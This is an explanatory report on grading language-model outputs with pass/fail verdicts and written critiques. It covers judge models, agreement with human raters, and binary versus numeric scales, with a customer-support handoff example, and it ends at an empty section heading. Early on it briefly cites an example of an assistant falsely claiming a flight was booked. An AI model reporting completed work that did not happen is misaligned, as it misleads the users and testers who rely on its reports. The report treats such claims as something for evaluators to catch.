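# Pass/fail rubrics with written critiques for grading language model outputs, and measuring agreement between human and model graders

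## What a pass/fail grade with a critique is

A pass/fail grade with a critique is a label of pass or fail that a rater gives to a language model's output, along with a short written reason for the label. The rater may be a person, or another language model that uses a person's instructions and examples to imitate that person's grading. Companies grade this way when they test products built on language models, and researchers do so when they score models on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks for comparing models.

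The *output* is what the system under test produced, either a single answer or the full record of a session, including actions such as database look-ups. A *criterion* is one stated requirement that an output meets or does not meet. A *rubric* is the set of criteria, with definitions and examples, that raters use to grade. The *verdict* is the pass or fail label on a single criterion or on the whole output, and the *critique* is the written reason for it. A *judge* consists of a language model that gives verdicts and its prompt (the written instructions it receives). The *reference labels* are the human verdicts used to check a judge.

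### When code is enough

Many outputs can be graded without a rater. To test whether an assistant creates a new contact on request, *AI Evals* on hamel.dev, by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluation, recommends a few lines of code that query the database afterwards and confirm that exactly one matching record exists. Such a check is easy to run and gives the same result every time. It can also catch a false claim that a reader might accept. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking assistant that ends a session by writing "Your flight has been booked", and a tester would need to check the database to confirm that the reservation exists.

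Grading by code goes wrong when correct answers vary in ways the code's author did not foresee. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grading program rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after this and other faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive set-up.

This kind of check can't grade answers to open-ended requests. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a conversation with both a closed and an open-ended question. The first is a multiple-choice question about what happens to the money supply if the Federal Reserve buys bonds, and a program can grade the reply by matching a letter. The user then asks how this affects their daily life, with three examples. One model repeated phrases about the money supply, while another explained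 effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. A reader sees the difference at once, but a program has no answer key to match. Older metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer don't help much either, because two good answers may have few words in common.

Real tests tend to combine code and model graders. Anthropic's sample test for a refund assistant uses code to confirm that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, and a model to grade whether the assistant explained the resolution clearly. That guide's general advice is to use code where possible and a model where necessary, with human grading to check the model.

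### The running example

One example is a customer-support assistant for an online shop. The shop's policy requires a human to take over when the customer asks for one, the customer reports an injury from a product, or the refund exceeds 200 dollars. The criterion is *hands the customer to a human when policy requires it*.

Code can check part of this. It can look up the size of the refund in the database and use the session log to check whether the assistant opened a transfer. But no database field records that a customer has asked for a person, and customers ask in many ways. "Is there anybody there I can talk to?" is clearly a request for a person, but somebody has to decide whether "I've had enough of this bot" counts as one.

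The table shows one output that passes and one that fails.

| Output | Verdict | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| A customer writes that her new kettle gave her an electric shock and asks how to return it. The assistant tells her to unplug it, transfers her to the safety desk with the order number and her description, and tells her that a person will ring within the hour. | Pass | The customer reported an injury from a product, which the policy reserves for a person, and the assistant transferred her in its first reply with the details the safety desk needs. It should also have asked whether she needed medical help, but that lies outside this criterion, so the output passes. |
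| A customer complains about a late parcel and then asks whether he can just talk to someone about it. The assistant apologises, refunds the 40-dollar delivery charge and closes the session. | Fail | The customer asked to talk to someone, which the policy treats as a request for a person, and the assistant never opened a transfer. The refund was correct and may have satisfied him, but the policy makes no exception for a problem that the assistant has solved. |

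One could disagree with the second verdict, because the customer got his money and may have been glad not to wait in a queue. But the critique makes the facts of the session clear, so any disagreement is about the shop's policy.

The criterion also doesn't catch needless transfers. A session in which none of the three cases arises passes automatically, even if the assistant transfers the customer for no reason, so an assistant that transferred every customer immediately would pass every session. Anthropic's engineers had the same problem when they tested web search in Claude, because a test set that covers only cases where a model should search can produce a model that searches for almost everything. A shop that cares about needless transfers therefore needs a separate criterion for them. hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate sessions with human handoffs?* (2025) lists early transfers, late transfers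 and transfers that leave the human without the context as common failures. It also recommends continuing the record until the customer's need is met or the session ends, because a record that stops at the transfer cannot show whether the person who took over had enough information.

### From a person's verdicts to a judge

A person who knows the policy, such as the shop's head of customer service, first reads real sessions and writes a verdict and a critique for each. Husain and Shankar advise against writing a detailed rubric before this reading, because reviewers working through a checklist overlook problems that aren't on it, and their idea of a good output changes as they see more outputs (*criteria drift*). The critiques eventually provide the material for a rubric. If three of them depend on whether a complaint about "this bot" is a request to speak to a person, the rubric needs a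 rule for such complaints, with one example that counts as a request and one that doesn't.

The judge's prompt then contains the rubric, a few graded sessions with their critiques, and a new session to grade. To test the judge, the shop runs it on sessions that the head of customer service has already graded and that were not used to write the prompt. Her verdicts are the reference labels. Where the judge's verdict differs from hers, somebody reads both critiques and works out whether the prompt lacked something, the rubric was vague, or she made a mistake. Once the two agree well enough, the judge can grade the thousands of sessions that nobody has time to read, while she keeps checking a sample.

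*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reprints the grading prompt of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. In each call, the judge receives a conversation and one criterion, and returns an explanation followed by true or false. If the criterion contains several requirements and the reply misses one, the judge returns false.

Reference labels are one competent person's decisions, and another might have decided differently. According to Anthropic's guide, a task is good if two experts working independently would reach the same verdict. If two managers at the shop interpret "I've had enough of this bot" differently, no judge can agree with both, and improving the judge's prompt will not help until the managers agree on a rule.

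### One output at a time, or two side by side

Pass/fail grading with a critique judges one output by itself. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues describe weaknesses in both methods. In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 20 systems make 190 pairs for every question. The order of the answers can also affect the rater's choice. GPT-4, an OpenAI model of that time, kept its original choice in only 65% of cases when the researchers swapped two very similar answers. Single-output grading can miss small differences between two answers, and its scores may shift when the tester replaces the judge model.

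Eugene Yan's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators*, a survey of about two dozen papers, describes comparing outputs as more reliable for subjective qualities such as tone and persuasiveness, and grading them one at a time as suited to questions like whether a reply violates a policy. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends either pairwise comparison or pass/fail grading where reliability matters.

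Comparing two outputs doesn't show whether either one meets the handoff criterion. Two versions of the assistant might both leave the woman with the kettle without a person to talk to, and a rater who compared them would still pick a winner. From here on, this report covers single-output grading.

### Critique shadowing

Language models were writing critiques of other models' answers before researchers had studied them much as graders. Yan describes one early use, Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model wrote critiques of harmful replies and then wrote less harmful versions for further training. Model judges spread after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues published what they described as the first systematic study of the idea. They found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between two answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This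 doesn't show whether a judge can apply a shop's handoff policy, which the shop has to test on its own sessions.

Hamel Husain's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide published in October 2024, named the pairing of expert pass/fail verdicts with written critiques "critique shadowing". Husain offered it as a remedy after helping more than 30 companies set up their testing and repeatedly finding dashboards full of scores from 1 to 5 that nobody could act on.

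The method has seven steps. (1) The developers find the principal domain expert, the one person whose judgment decides whether the product is acceptable. For a support chatbot, Husain suggests the customer service director. (2) They build a dataset that covers the product's features, situations and types of user, from real sessions, invented requests or both. (3) The expert gives each output a pass or a fail, based only on whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, and writes a critique. Husain starts with around 30 outputs and continues until no new kinds of failure turn up. (4) The developers fix the obvious errors in the product and return to the expert's review. (5) They build the judge, using the expert's critiques as examples in its prompt, and revise the prompt until its verdicts match the expert's closely enough. (6) They run the judge on more outputs, calculate failure rates for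 each feature, situation and type of user, and sort the failures by cause. (7) If one kind of failure persists, they build a specialised judge for it, or a code check if code will do. They repeat the cycle at intervals and whenever something important changes, such as the product's underlying model.

The critique records why the expert decided as she did and later teaches the judge to decide the same way, so Husain wants it detailed enough for a new employee to understand. He also recommends using one expert, if possible, for consistency, a point Simon Willison highlighted in *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results* (2024), his short summary of the guide. The handoff criterion in the running example is closer to step 7 than to step 3, because it covers only one known kind of failure and not the rest of the session.

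Husain's evidence comes from his own consulting work, including a worked example at the software company Honeycomb. The guide doesn't compare these results with those of teams that graded differently. He acknowledges that the judge may matter less than the reading people must do to build it, and calls building one a "hack" to get them to look carefully at their data. A team could therefore build a mediocre judge and still end up with a better product.

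### Where the format is in use

Pass/fail grading with critiques began in product testing, and large vendors now sell tools for it. Google Cloud's *Evaluation overview* recommends "adaptive rubrics", in which a model writes a list of pass/fail tests for each prompt and a judge then gives the response a verdict and a reason on each test. In Google's example, the prompt requests an optimistic four-sentence summary of an article on renewable energy. The response passes as a summary and passes on length, but fails on tone because its last sentence mentions problems with the electricity grid, for a pass rate of 66.7%. A short program could have checked the length. Adaptive rubrics reverse the order of critique shadowing, because the criteria are written before any expert has read an output. According to Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*, developers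 can steer the criteria with written guidelines and review the results, but the tool doesn't require either.

Research benchmarks that use this format differ in which verdicts get a critique. The judge in *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, lists only the criteria that a plan fails, each with quoted evidence and a rationale, and every unlisted criterion counts as a pass. *MA-Bench* adopted the judge only after comparing its verdicts with those of four human planners. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), the judge writes a justification for every criterion, pass or fail, without access to the human experts' verdicts. Yes/no criteria are now common enough that *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tests the judges themselves on 2,458 such decisions, drawn from research reports and records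 of programming work.

Safety testers have adopted criterion-by-criterion grading for conversations in which a bad reply could hurt someone. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026) compares model judges with a human consensus on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. One of its criteria, "No Referral", closely resembles the shop's handoff rule, and one judge matched the human consensus perfectly on that criterion.

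*SAFE-Teen* (2026) covers chatbot conversations with adolescents about mental health. Its judge returns a pass or a fail on each criterion and cites the chatbot message that decided the grade, if there is one. If the chatbot had to act but never replied, the judge returns a fail and cites no message. Clinicians recorded their own view of each conversation before seeing the judge's result, so it couldn't influence them. Joint sessions brought the clinicians' ratings closer together, but some disagreements persisted, and replies that only partly met a criterion were especially hard to grade.

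## Two labels or a numeric scale

Critique shadowing uses pass/fail labels rather than numeric scores. Husain, Shankar and Yan all recommend two labels over a scale, and most of their reasons are sensible. But their claim about sample sizes is usually wrong, and few experiments have compared the two formats fairly.

### The case for two labels

The most common complaint about scales is that the boundaries between points are unclear. In his guide on hamel.dev, Husain asks, "What makes something a 3 versus a 4?" and answers that nobody knows. Eugene Yan makes the same complaint in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* (2025), writing that people give different marks even with a detailed rubric and that a judge will struggle wherever people do. Suppose the shop graded handoffs from 1 to 5, and the assistant transferred an injured customer only after four messages of troubleshooting. Two managers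 who agree on everything that happened in the session might still give different scores, one a 3 because the customer reached a person and the other a 2 because it took too long.

Researchers have measured this problem, though mostly on longer scales. *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire* found that adults in three countries could not reliably tell some of the answer categories apart, and it recommended five or six points, not two. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a similar result for GPT-4, which marked answers out of ten on ELITR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark. When researchers compared these marks with human scores, they found that the marks separated only three groups of answers (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10). Ten points were too many for GPT-4, but it could still distinguish more than two levels.

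In *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (hamel.dev, 2025), Husain and Shankar add that people choose middle values to avoid hard decisions, but they give no figures. A grader can also choose a middle mark because the output met half of a requirement, and the mark alone doesn't show which reason applied.

The claim that two labels are faster has better support. Dolnicar, Grün and Leisch (2011), in *Quick, simple and reliable*, asked 148 Australian students to rate six fast-food chains on eleven attributes, first with yes or no and a week later on a six-point scale. The yes/no version took four minutes on average and the six-point version took six. About 70% called the yes/no version easy, compared with 45% for the six-point version. But over 66 ratings, the two extra minutes come to less than two seconds per rating. Someone who reads a long support session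 and then writes a critique will hardly notice the difference, unless the scale leads to arguments with colleagues about whether an output is a 3 or a 4.

The last argument is Husain's original complaint about dashboards, that people can act on a pass or a fail but not on a 3 or a 4. Yan describes stakeholders who ask for fine-grained scores so they can move the threshold later. In Yan's experience, they never do, and they end up asking for a recommended threshold and reporting a pass rate.

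This is all based on experience, and nobody seems to have measured whether teams with pass/fail labels fix more problems. Husain also reports, again without data, that experts' judgments tended not to correlate with the 1-to-5 metrics on the dashboards he saw. One could also object that much of the benefit comes from the critique, since a developer learns as much about the late transfer from a 2 with a written reason as from a fail with the same reason. But the 2 doesn't show whether the shop finds the session acceptable, and someone has to decide that before the assistant goes live.

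### Do scales need larger samples?

According to hamel.dev, detecting a statistical difference takes a larger sample with a 1-to-5 scale than with pass/fail labels. But if the rater grades accurately, the 1-to-5 scale takes a smaller sample.

Suppose the quality of outputs follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a rater can score each output's quality exactly. The average of n scores then estimates μ with variance σ²/n. A pass/fail rater records only which side of a line each output falls on. Let p be the share of outputs that fail, and φ the height of the standard bell curve at the line. The observed failure share has variance p(1 − p)/n. When μ moves slightly, the failure share moves by φ/σ for each unit of μ, so an estimate of μ from the pass/fail labels has variance σ²p(1 − p)/(nφ²). If information means one divided by the variance, the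 labels keep this fraction of the information in the scores about a small shift in the mean:

φ² / (p(1 − p))

With the line at the median, p is 0.5 and φ is 0.399, so the fraction is 0.159/0.25, or about 0.64 (exactly 2/π). The pass/fail rater therefore needs π/2 times as many outputs (about 1.57 times) to detect the same shift.

The loss grows as the line moves away from the middle. The last column of the table shows roughly how many outputs per version the shop needs for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of a fifth of a standard deviation, at the usual 5% significance level.

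| What the rater records | Information kept | Outputs needed, relative to exact scores | Outputs per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 100% | 1.00 | 390 |
| Pass/fail, 50% fail | 64% | 1.57 | 620 |
| Pass/fail, 25% fail | 54% | 1.86 | 730 |
| Pass/fail, 10% fail | 34% | 2.92 | 1,150 |
| Pass/fail, 5% fail | 22% | 4.47 | 1,750 |

The lower rows matter most in practice, because a product that is ready for customers doesn't fail half the time. If one session in ten fails, pass/fail labels discard about two thirds of the information exact scores would give about a shift in average quality. A few more labels would avoid much of this loss. With the best cutoffs, three labels keep 81% of the information and five keep 92%.

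Even without rater error, pass/fail labels can need fewer outputs than five-point marks if a tester compares two versions' marks with a general test for any difference in the distribution, instead of comparing averages. The general test has to allow for many patterns of difference, so it needs about 5% more outputs than pass/fail labels with the line at the median. But this is a reason to compare averages, and the five-point marks still need fewer outputs if one session in ten fails.

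The calculation also assumes that quality comes in degrees and that the shop wants to know its average. Neither holds for the handoff criterion. When a customer asks for a person, the assistant either opens a transfer or doesn't, so quality doesn't follow a bell curve and a numeric scale would add little. If the shop wants to know how many customers were left without a person, the share of failures measures that directly. The shop could estimate that share with fewer outputs from the mean and spread of numeric scores, but it would have to assume that the bell curve fits the scores in the tail, where the failures are.

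### Adding rater error

The better argument for two labels is that raters make mistakes. Suppose each score is the output's true quality plus a random error. The *reliability* of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between outputs. Scores with reliability r carry r times as much information as exact scores. Pass/fail labels split at the median and applied without error carry 0.64 times as much as exact scores, so they are more informative than the scale only if its reliability is below about 0.64. If the pass/fail line is at the 10th percentile, the scale's reliability would have to be below 0.34.

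The weak point is the assumption "without any error". If the head of customer service misses a request for a person in the ninth message of a long session, she will give the session a 5 instead of a 2, and a pass instead of a fail. She made the error before she chose a label, so changing the labels doesn't remove it. If she bases her verdicts on the same unreliable impression as her scores, they carry 0.64r of the information, where r is the reliability. At a reliability of 0.5, that is 32%, against 50% for the scale.

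Other errors come from the labels. A rater may form the same impression of a session every time and still waver between a 3 and a 4 because nobody has defined them. If both would count as a pass, switching to pass/fail removes that error. The better format therefore depends on how much error each removes or adds. If the scale's reliability is 0.5, the impression behind a pass/fail verdict split at the median needs a reliability of at least 0.79 (0.5 times 1.57) for pass/fail to do as well. A clear rule for what counts as a request for a person might achieve that, but an instruction to fail "bad" sessions probably wouldn't.

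People can also draw the pass line in different places. Dolnicar and colleagues worked out which points on a six-point scale each student treated as a yes. For 59%, it was the top three, but 21% said yes only for the top two, and 13% said yes for the top four. Two graders who differ in this way could hold the same view of an output and still give opposite verdicts. Having a single expert do the grading avoids this problem, and a written rule for what passes reduces it.

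Model judges have a related problem with texts near any category boundary. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) varied the format, range and sign of the rating scales that models used to score texts. About one text in five changed category when the scale's design changed. Changing the sign affected the scores least but changed the category of the most texts, because even a small change in score can move a text across a nearby boundary.

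### Numeric ranges and agreement with people

Some advocates of scales will cite *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026), which compared three numeric scales. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students used the scales in random order. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Mistral-7B.

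The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares the real differences between items with the differences between raters. It is 1 when raters give identical scores, and it falls if one rater always scores higher than another, which an ordinary correlation would not reflect. The ICC between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The average gap between the two scores was 11.1%, 12.2% and 11.5% of the scale's range, respectively.

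The pooled figures hide large differences between tasks:

| Benchmark | What the raters scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice | Moral judgments | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
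| MT-Bench | Quality of open-ended answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

On the most subjective tasks, the models disagreed with one another as well as with the students. On the 0–5 scale, the reliability of the model panel fell from 0.969 for sentence similarity to 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on SummEval. The human panel's reliability stayed at 0.899 and 0.930 on those two, so people could score these tasks consistently.

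The 0–5 scale's lead over 0–100 is small and not very stable. The 0–100 scale did best on STS-B, and 0–10 did best on MT-Bench. When Li and colleagues reran two of the models at four temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words), 0–5 did best in five of the eight runs, tied in one and did worse than 0–100 in two. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the human average was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral-7B.

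More importantly for this choice, Li and colleagues didn't test a binary scale, and they allowed fractional scores on all three scales they tested, so a rater using the 0–5 scale could give a 3.7. The experiment therefore compared numeric ranges rather than different numbers of labels, and its result isn't evidence that six labels are better than two, or that fewer labels are better.

It does allow a rough check on the 0.64 threshold. The human panel's reliability on the 0–5 scale was 0.957. If that describes the average of all twelve students, as it appears to, a standard conversion (the Spearman–Brown formula) gives about 0.65 for one student, almost exactly the break-even point. The same conversion gives about 0.43 for one student on MT-Bench and 0.22 for one model. On open-ended quality, then, a single rater's scores are unreliable enough that an error-free pass/fail line would do better,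 but these are also the tasks where an error-free line is hardest to imagine. The estimates probably understate the reliability of scales a little, since the ICC counts a rater's consistent strictness as error, even though it cancels out when the same rater grades both versions of the assistant.

The choice of numeric range can change a judge's scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same outputs on the same criteria using thirteen ranges, then converted every score to a 0–100 scale. Compared with the 0–5 range, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points, which is half a step on the 0–5 scale. The rate was 19.9% on tasks that need judgment and 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. Some of the ranges, such as 0.74 to 1.48, were deliberately unusual and would not be used in a product. But on IFEval, a test of following instructions,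 changing from 0–5 to 0–10 also moved a fifth of the scores by more than 10 points. The study did not test pass/fail labels, but its results are a good reason not to change a scale halfway through a project.

### Direct comparisons with finer labels

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, provides evidence for using two labels. It tests "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports, against 2,593 criteria written by people. Nine experts and three judge models graded the same 303 reports, and each criterion could be satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Agreement between judges and experts was 0.53 to 0.57 with three labels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two, measured by macro F1 (a score that weighs missed cases against false alarms for each label, then averages over the labels). Sharma and colleagues conclude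 that partial credit adds ambiguity without improving discrimination.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The two-label results came from merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied" after the grading, not from asking raters for a pass or a fail. Merging labels can't create disagreements, and it counts two raters who had split between "partially" and "not" as agreeing, so the share of matching verdicts could only rise or stay the same.

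The macro F1 expected from chance also depends on the number of labels. A judge that guessed at random, using each label as often as the experts did, would score about 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three. Rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1, the results become roughly 0.43 to 0.52 for two labels and 0.29 to 0.35 for three. Agreement is still higher with two labels, but by less than the raw scores suggest. Merging the labels did little harm to the benchmark's main result, because the three agents ranked in the same order with partial credit (67.7%, 66.4% and 56.6%) and without it (61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%).

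*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite recommendation. Its judges graded how well models call software tools, with marks of 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers examined the pairs of judges that agreed most and least, and in both, about 95% of the disagreements involved a 0.5. This is weaker evidence against a middle label than it seems, because without one those cases would have to be marked 0 or 1, and the judges might still disagree about them.

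Based on the published counts, the less consistent pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, disagreed on about 30% of verdicts. Counting every 0.5 as a fail reduces that only to about 27%. Counting every 0.5 as a pass reduces it to about 3%, though largely because nearly everything then passes. Most of their disagreements were about whether an output was fully or only partly correct. If only fully correct outputs pass, graders still have to make that distinction, so removing the middle label would barely have reduced disagreement.

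Verma and colleagues recommend keeping all three marks because the ranking of judges changed completely when they reduced the marks to two. But they converted each 0.5 to whichever verdict matched the reference, so every 0.5 counted as correct. GPT-5.4 gave a 0.5 in 28.2% of its verdicts and gained 11.9 points. The new ranking therefore favored judges that gave more 0.5s, and it doesn't show how the judges would have done if asked for a pass or a fail.

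In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges grade the same 15,406 answers separately as accept or reject, from 1 to 5, and from 0 to 100. They wanted to pick the best answer to each of about 4,000 prompts to use as training data. With accept/reject, two or more answers tied for best on 77–78% of prompts, so the researchers had to choose among them at random. Ties fell to 60–66% of prompts on the 1-to-5 scale and 40–47% on the 0-to-100 scale.

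The picks also matched the reference's top choice less often with two labels, in 48–51% of prompts for accept/reject compared with 54–62% for 0–100. Random picking would have matched it in 36%. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 0–100 scale's 101 values and strongly preferred multiples of five, so most of its extra precision went unused. Gondara and colleagues calculate that the 0–100 scale was equivalent to between 7 and 12 equally used levels, and the 1-to-5 scale to between 3 and 4.

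They then trained models on the selected answers. Accept/reject did worse than the 1-to-5 scale in all twelve comparisons, but the differences were too small for the experiment to confirm. The results are limited as evidence about pass/fail grading with critiques, because the reference was GPT-4 scores rather than human labels and no judge wrote a critique before its verdict. The judges had their reasoning switched off and room for only a few words.

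The same experiment shows how an agreement statistic can make two labels look better than they are. Suppose the true order of three answers is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B and rejects C. One common version of Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, gives this judge 0.82 because it adjusts for ties. But someone using the judge to find the best answer would pick A only half the time. Accept/reject was the best format for two of the three judges under that version of tau, but the worst for two of them under a version that doesn't adjust for ties.

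For model judges, adding points to the scale soon seems to stop helping. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared three-, five- and seven-point scales on a set of conversations. The five-point scale was modestly more reliable than the three-point one, but the seven-point scale brought no consistent gain and was sometimes worse. Benchmark users haven't settled on one format. In a single evaluation, *Dr.Credit* (2026) used yes/no verdicts for one benchmark, ResearchRubrics, and five levels for another, ResearchQA.

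### What questionnaires show

Psychologists and market researchers have argued for a century about how many points a rating scale should have. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people to rate a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 points and on one with 101. Most of them gave their ratings again one to three weeks later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.88 for two points, 0.86 for three, 0.94 for eight or nine, and 0.90 for 101. The two-point scale also did worst or nearly worst on the measures of validity, though those differences were often not statistically significant.

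Dolnicar and colleagues found no such penalty. In a small follow-up with 81 students, people who answered yes/no questions twice repeated 88.9% of their yes answers. People who answered twice on a six-point scale did exactly as well after the researchers split their answers at the midpoint. That split compares only the direction of the answers and ignores any extra detail in the six points. *One legacy of Mazanec* (Dolnicar and Leisch, 2012) reported that yes/no answers beat a seven-point scale on stability, validity and speed, with 100 people using each format.

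Reviews don't resolve the disagreement. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* describes an influential review by Cox, which treated choosing the number of options as a trade-off between signal and noise. Cox judged two or three options inadequate and saw no benefit beyond nine. But *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development* cites work in which scales with two, four, five and seven points were equally reliable, and only the three-point scale was less reliable.

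Part of the conflict is statistical. Preston and Colman point out that a scale with few points produces little variance, which lowers its correlations with other measures. More important for grading outputs, the questionnaire respondents were reporting opinions, which have a strength as well as a direction. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* notes that a two-point scale captures only the direction. The questionnaire evidence therefore applies more directly to grading whether an assistant's apology was warm, which is a matter of degree, than to grading whether it transferred a customer who asked for a person, which is not.

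One of Preston and Colman's results may explain why experts resist pass/fail grading. When people rated how well each scale let them express their feelings, the two-point scale scored 18 out of 100 and the 101-point scale scored 79. An expert who thinks a session was mostly fine will be just as frustrated by a bare pass, but a written critique lets her say that it was only mostly fine, which a two-point scale alone doesn't.

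### Choosing a format

Two labels fit best when someone has to make a decision with two outcomes, such as whether to release a new version, or when the aim is to count failures. The handoff criterion is one such case. Yan describes a product whose failure rate must stay below 5%. If 3% of 200 outputs fail, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 5.4%, so the team can't yet say that it has met the requirement. If 3% of 400 outputs fail, the upper end falls to 4.7%, and the team can say that it has. A mean score of 4.3 out of 5 would not show whether the product meets the requirement, since the same mean can come from sessions that are all decent or from mostly excellent ones and a few terrible ones.

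A scale is the better choice for ranking outputs that are already acceptable. If two versions of the assistant both transfer customers correctly in 99% of sessions, it will take thousands of pass/fail verdicts to tell them apart, and those verdicts won't measure how clearly each one explains refunds. The evidence favours a short scale of about five points, with a written description of each point, over a 0–100 scale. The shop can first fail every session that breaks the policy and then score only the rest, so that a pleasant tone can't make up for a missing transfer. Several yes/no criteria can also recover some of the detail that a single verdict loses.

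Some outputs need a third label, "cannot tell". Unlike "partly", it means that the rater lacks the evidence to decide, for instance because the session log breaks off just after the customer asks to speak to a person. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, by default lets the judge skip a criterion that it can't assess. Without such a label, the rater has to guess, and the guess looks like any other verdict in the results.

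The "cannot tell" label should be limited to cases where the rater lacks evidence, such as a missing log. Otherwise raters will use it like the middle of a numeric scale. A case like "I've had enough of this bot" shouldn't get the label, because the rater has all the evidence but the policy is unclear. Forcing a verdict on such a case still has its own problems.

The shop should also report the "cannot tell" cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sessions pass, 60 fail and 40 are marked "cannot tell". Leaving out the 40 gives a failure rate of 6.3%. The true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 10%, and it may well be near the top of that range if logs tend to break off when something goes wrong.

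## Splitting a rubric into yes/no criteria

Separate verdicts on each criterion show the shop what went wrong in a support session and let it count each kind of failure. With a single fail, the shop has to read the critique to learn what went wrong. Separate criteria may also help the judge notice errors, because judges often overlook definite mistakes when asked a question as broad as "how good is this answer?"

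In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested whether judge models lower their scores when errors are planted in good answers. They had GPT-4 Turbo damage its own answers in 22 ways, for example by changing a unit, misspelling words or removing a key fact, and students checked every change. On average, five judge models failed to mark the damaged answer down in more than half of cases. Some of the prompts included a rubric, but the judge still had to return one overall score. Sometimes a judge described the error correctly in its explanation but left the score unchanged. A separate criterion about units would have required the judge to give a verdict on a unit error.

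Newer models still miss many planted errors. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) applied the same idea to research agents. The best judges scored the damaged version lower in 46% of cases for errors in reasoning, 55% for errors in tool use and 48% for errors in the final report. Ties counted as misses, so these figures can't be compared with a 50% chance baseline. Judges did better when they examined the work piece by piece, though this method splits up the output rather than the rubric.

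### Making a criterion gradable

A gradable criterion contains one requirement, and its wording makes clear what passes and what fails. It comes with an example of each, and the rater has the evidence needed to apply it. The table shows how the shop might revise a vague first draft into gradable criteria.

| Draft | Wording | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant handles escalation well. | "Well" could refer to whether it transferred the customer, how quickly, what it told the human or how polite it was. |
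| 2 | The assistant hands the customer to a human when policy requires it. | The policy covers requests, injuries and large refunds, and a fail doesn't show which one the assistant missed. |
| 3 | If the customer asks for a human, the assistant transfers them. | Raters will disagree about what counts as asking, and about a transfer that comes ten messages later. |
| 4 | If the customer says in any words that they want to deal with a person, the assistant opens a transfer in its next reply. A complaint about the assistant counts only if the customer also says they want someone else. | The judge still needs examples and the session log. |

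Draft 3 leaves two parts of the policy to other checks. Code can check large refunds, and injuries get their own criterion. The rule about complaints in draft 4 is a policy decision that the head of customer service could reasonably have made the other way.

The examples should be borderline cases. Under draft 4, "I've had enough of this bot, who can I ring?" counts as a request, but "I've had enough of this bot" alone does not. An obvious request, such as "please transfer me to a person", would give the judge little guidance. The judge also needs the session log to check whether the assistant opened the transfer it promised.

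Narrow criteria can make the overall pass rate misleading, because most of them don't apply to most sessions. Suppose customers ask for a person in 50 of 1,000 sessions, and the assistant ignores 10 of those requests. If every other session counts as a pass, the pass rate is 99%, even though a fifth of the customers who asked for a person didn't get one. The judge should have a "does not apply" label, and the shop should calculate the failure rate over the remaining sessions.

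Some criteria are harder for judges than others. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 yes/no decisions about whether an answer followed an instruction. Most judges did worse than their own average on criteria about staying on topic, general quality, completing the task and keeping to a persona, all of which are hard to define precisely. They also did worse on format, which code can often check. The differences were mostly a few percentage points, but o3-mini was right about task completion only 72% of the time, compared with 81% overall.

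### BinEval: questions written by a model

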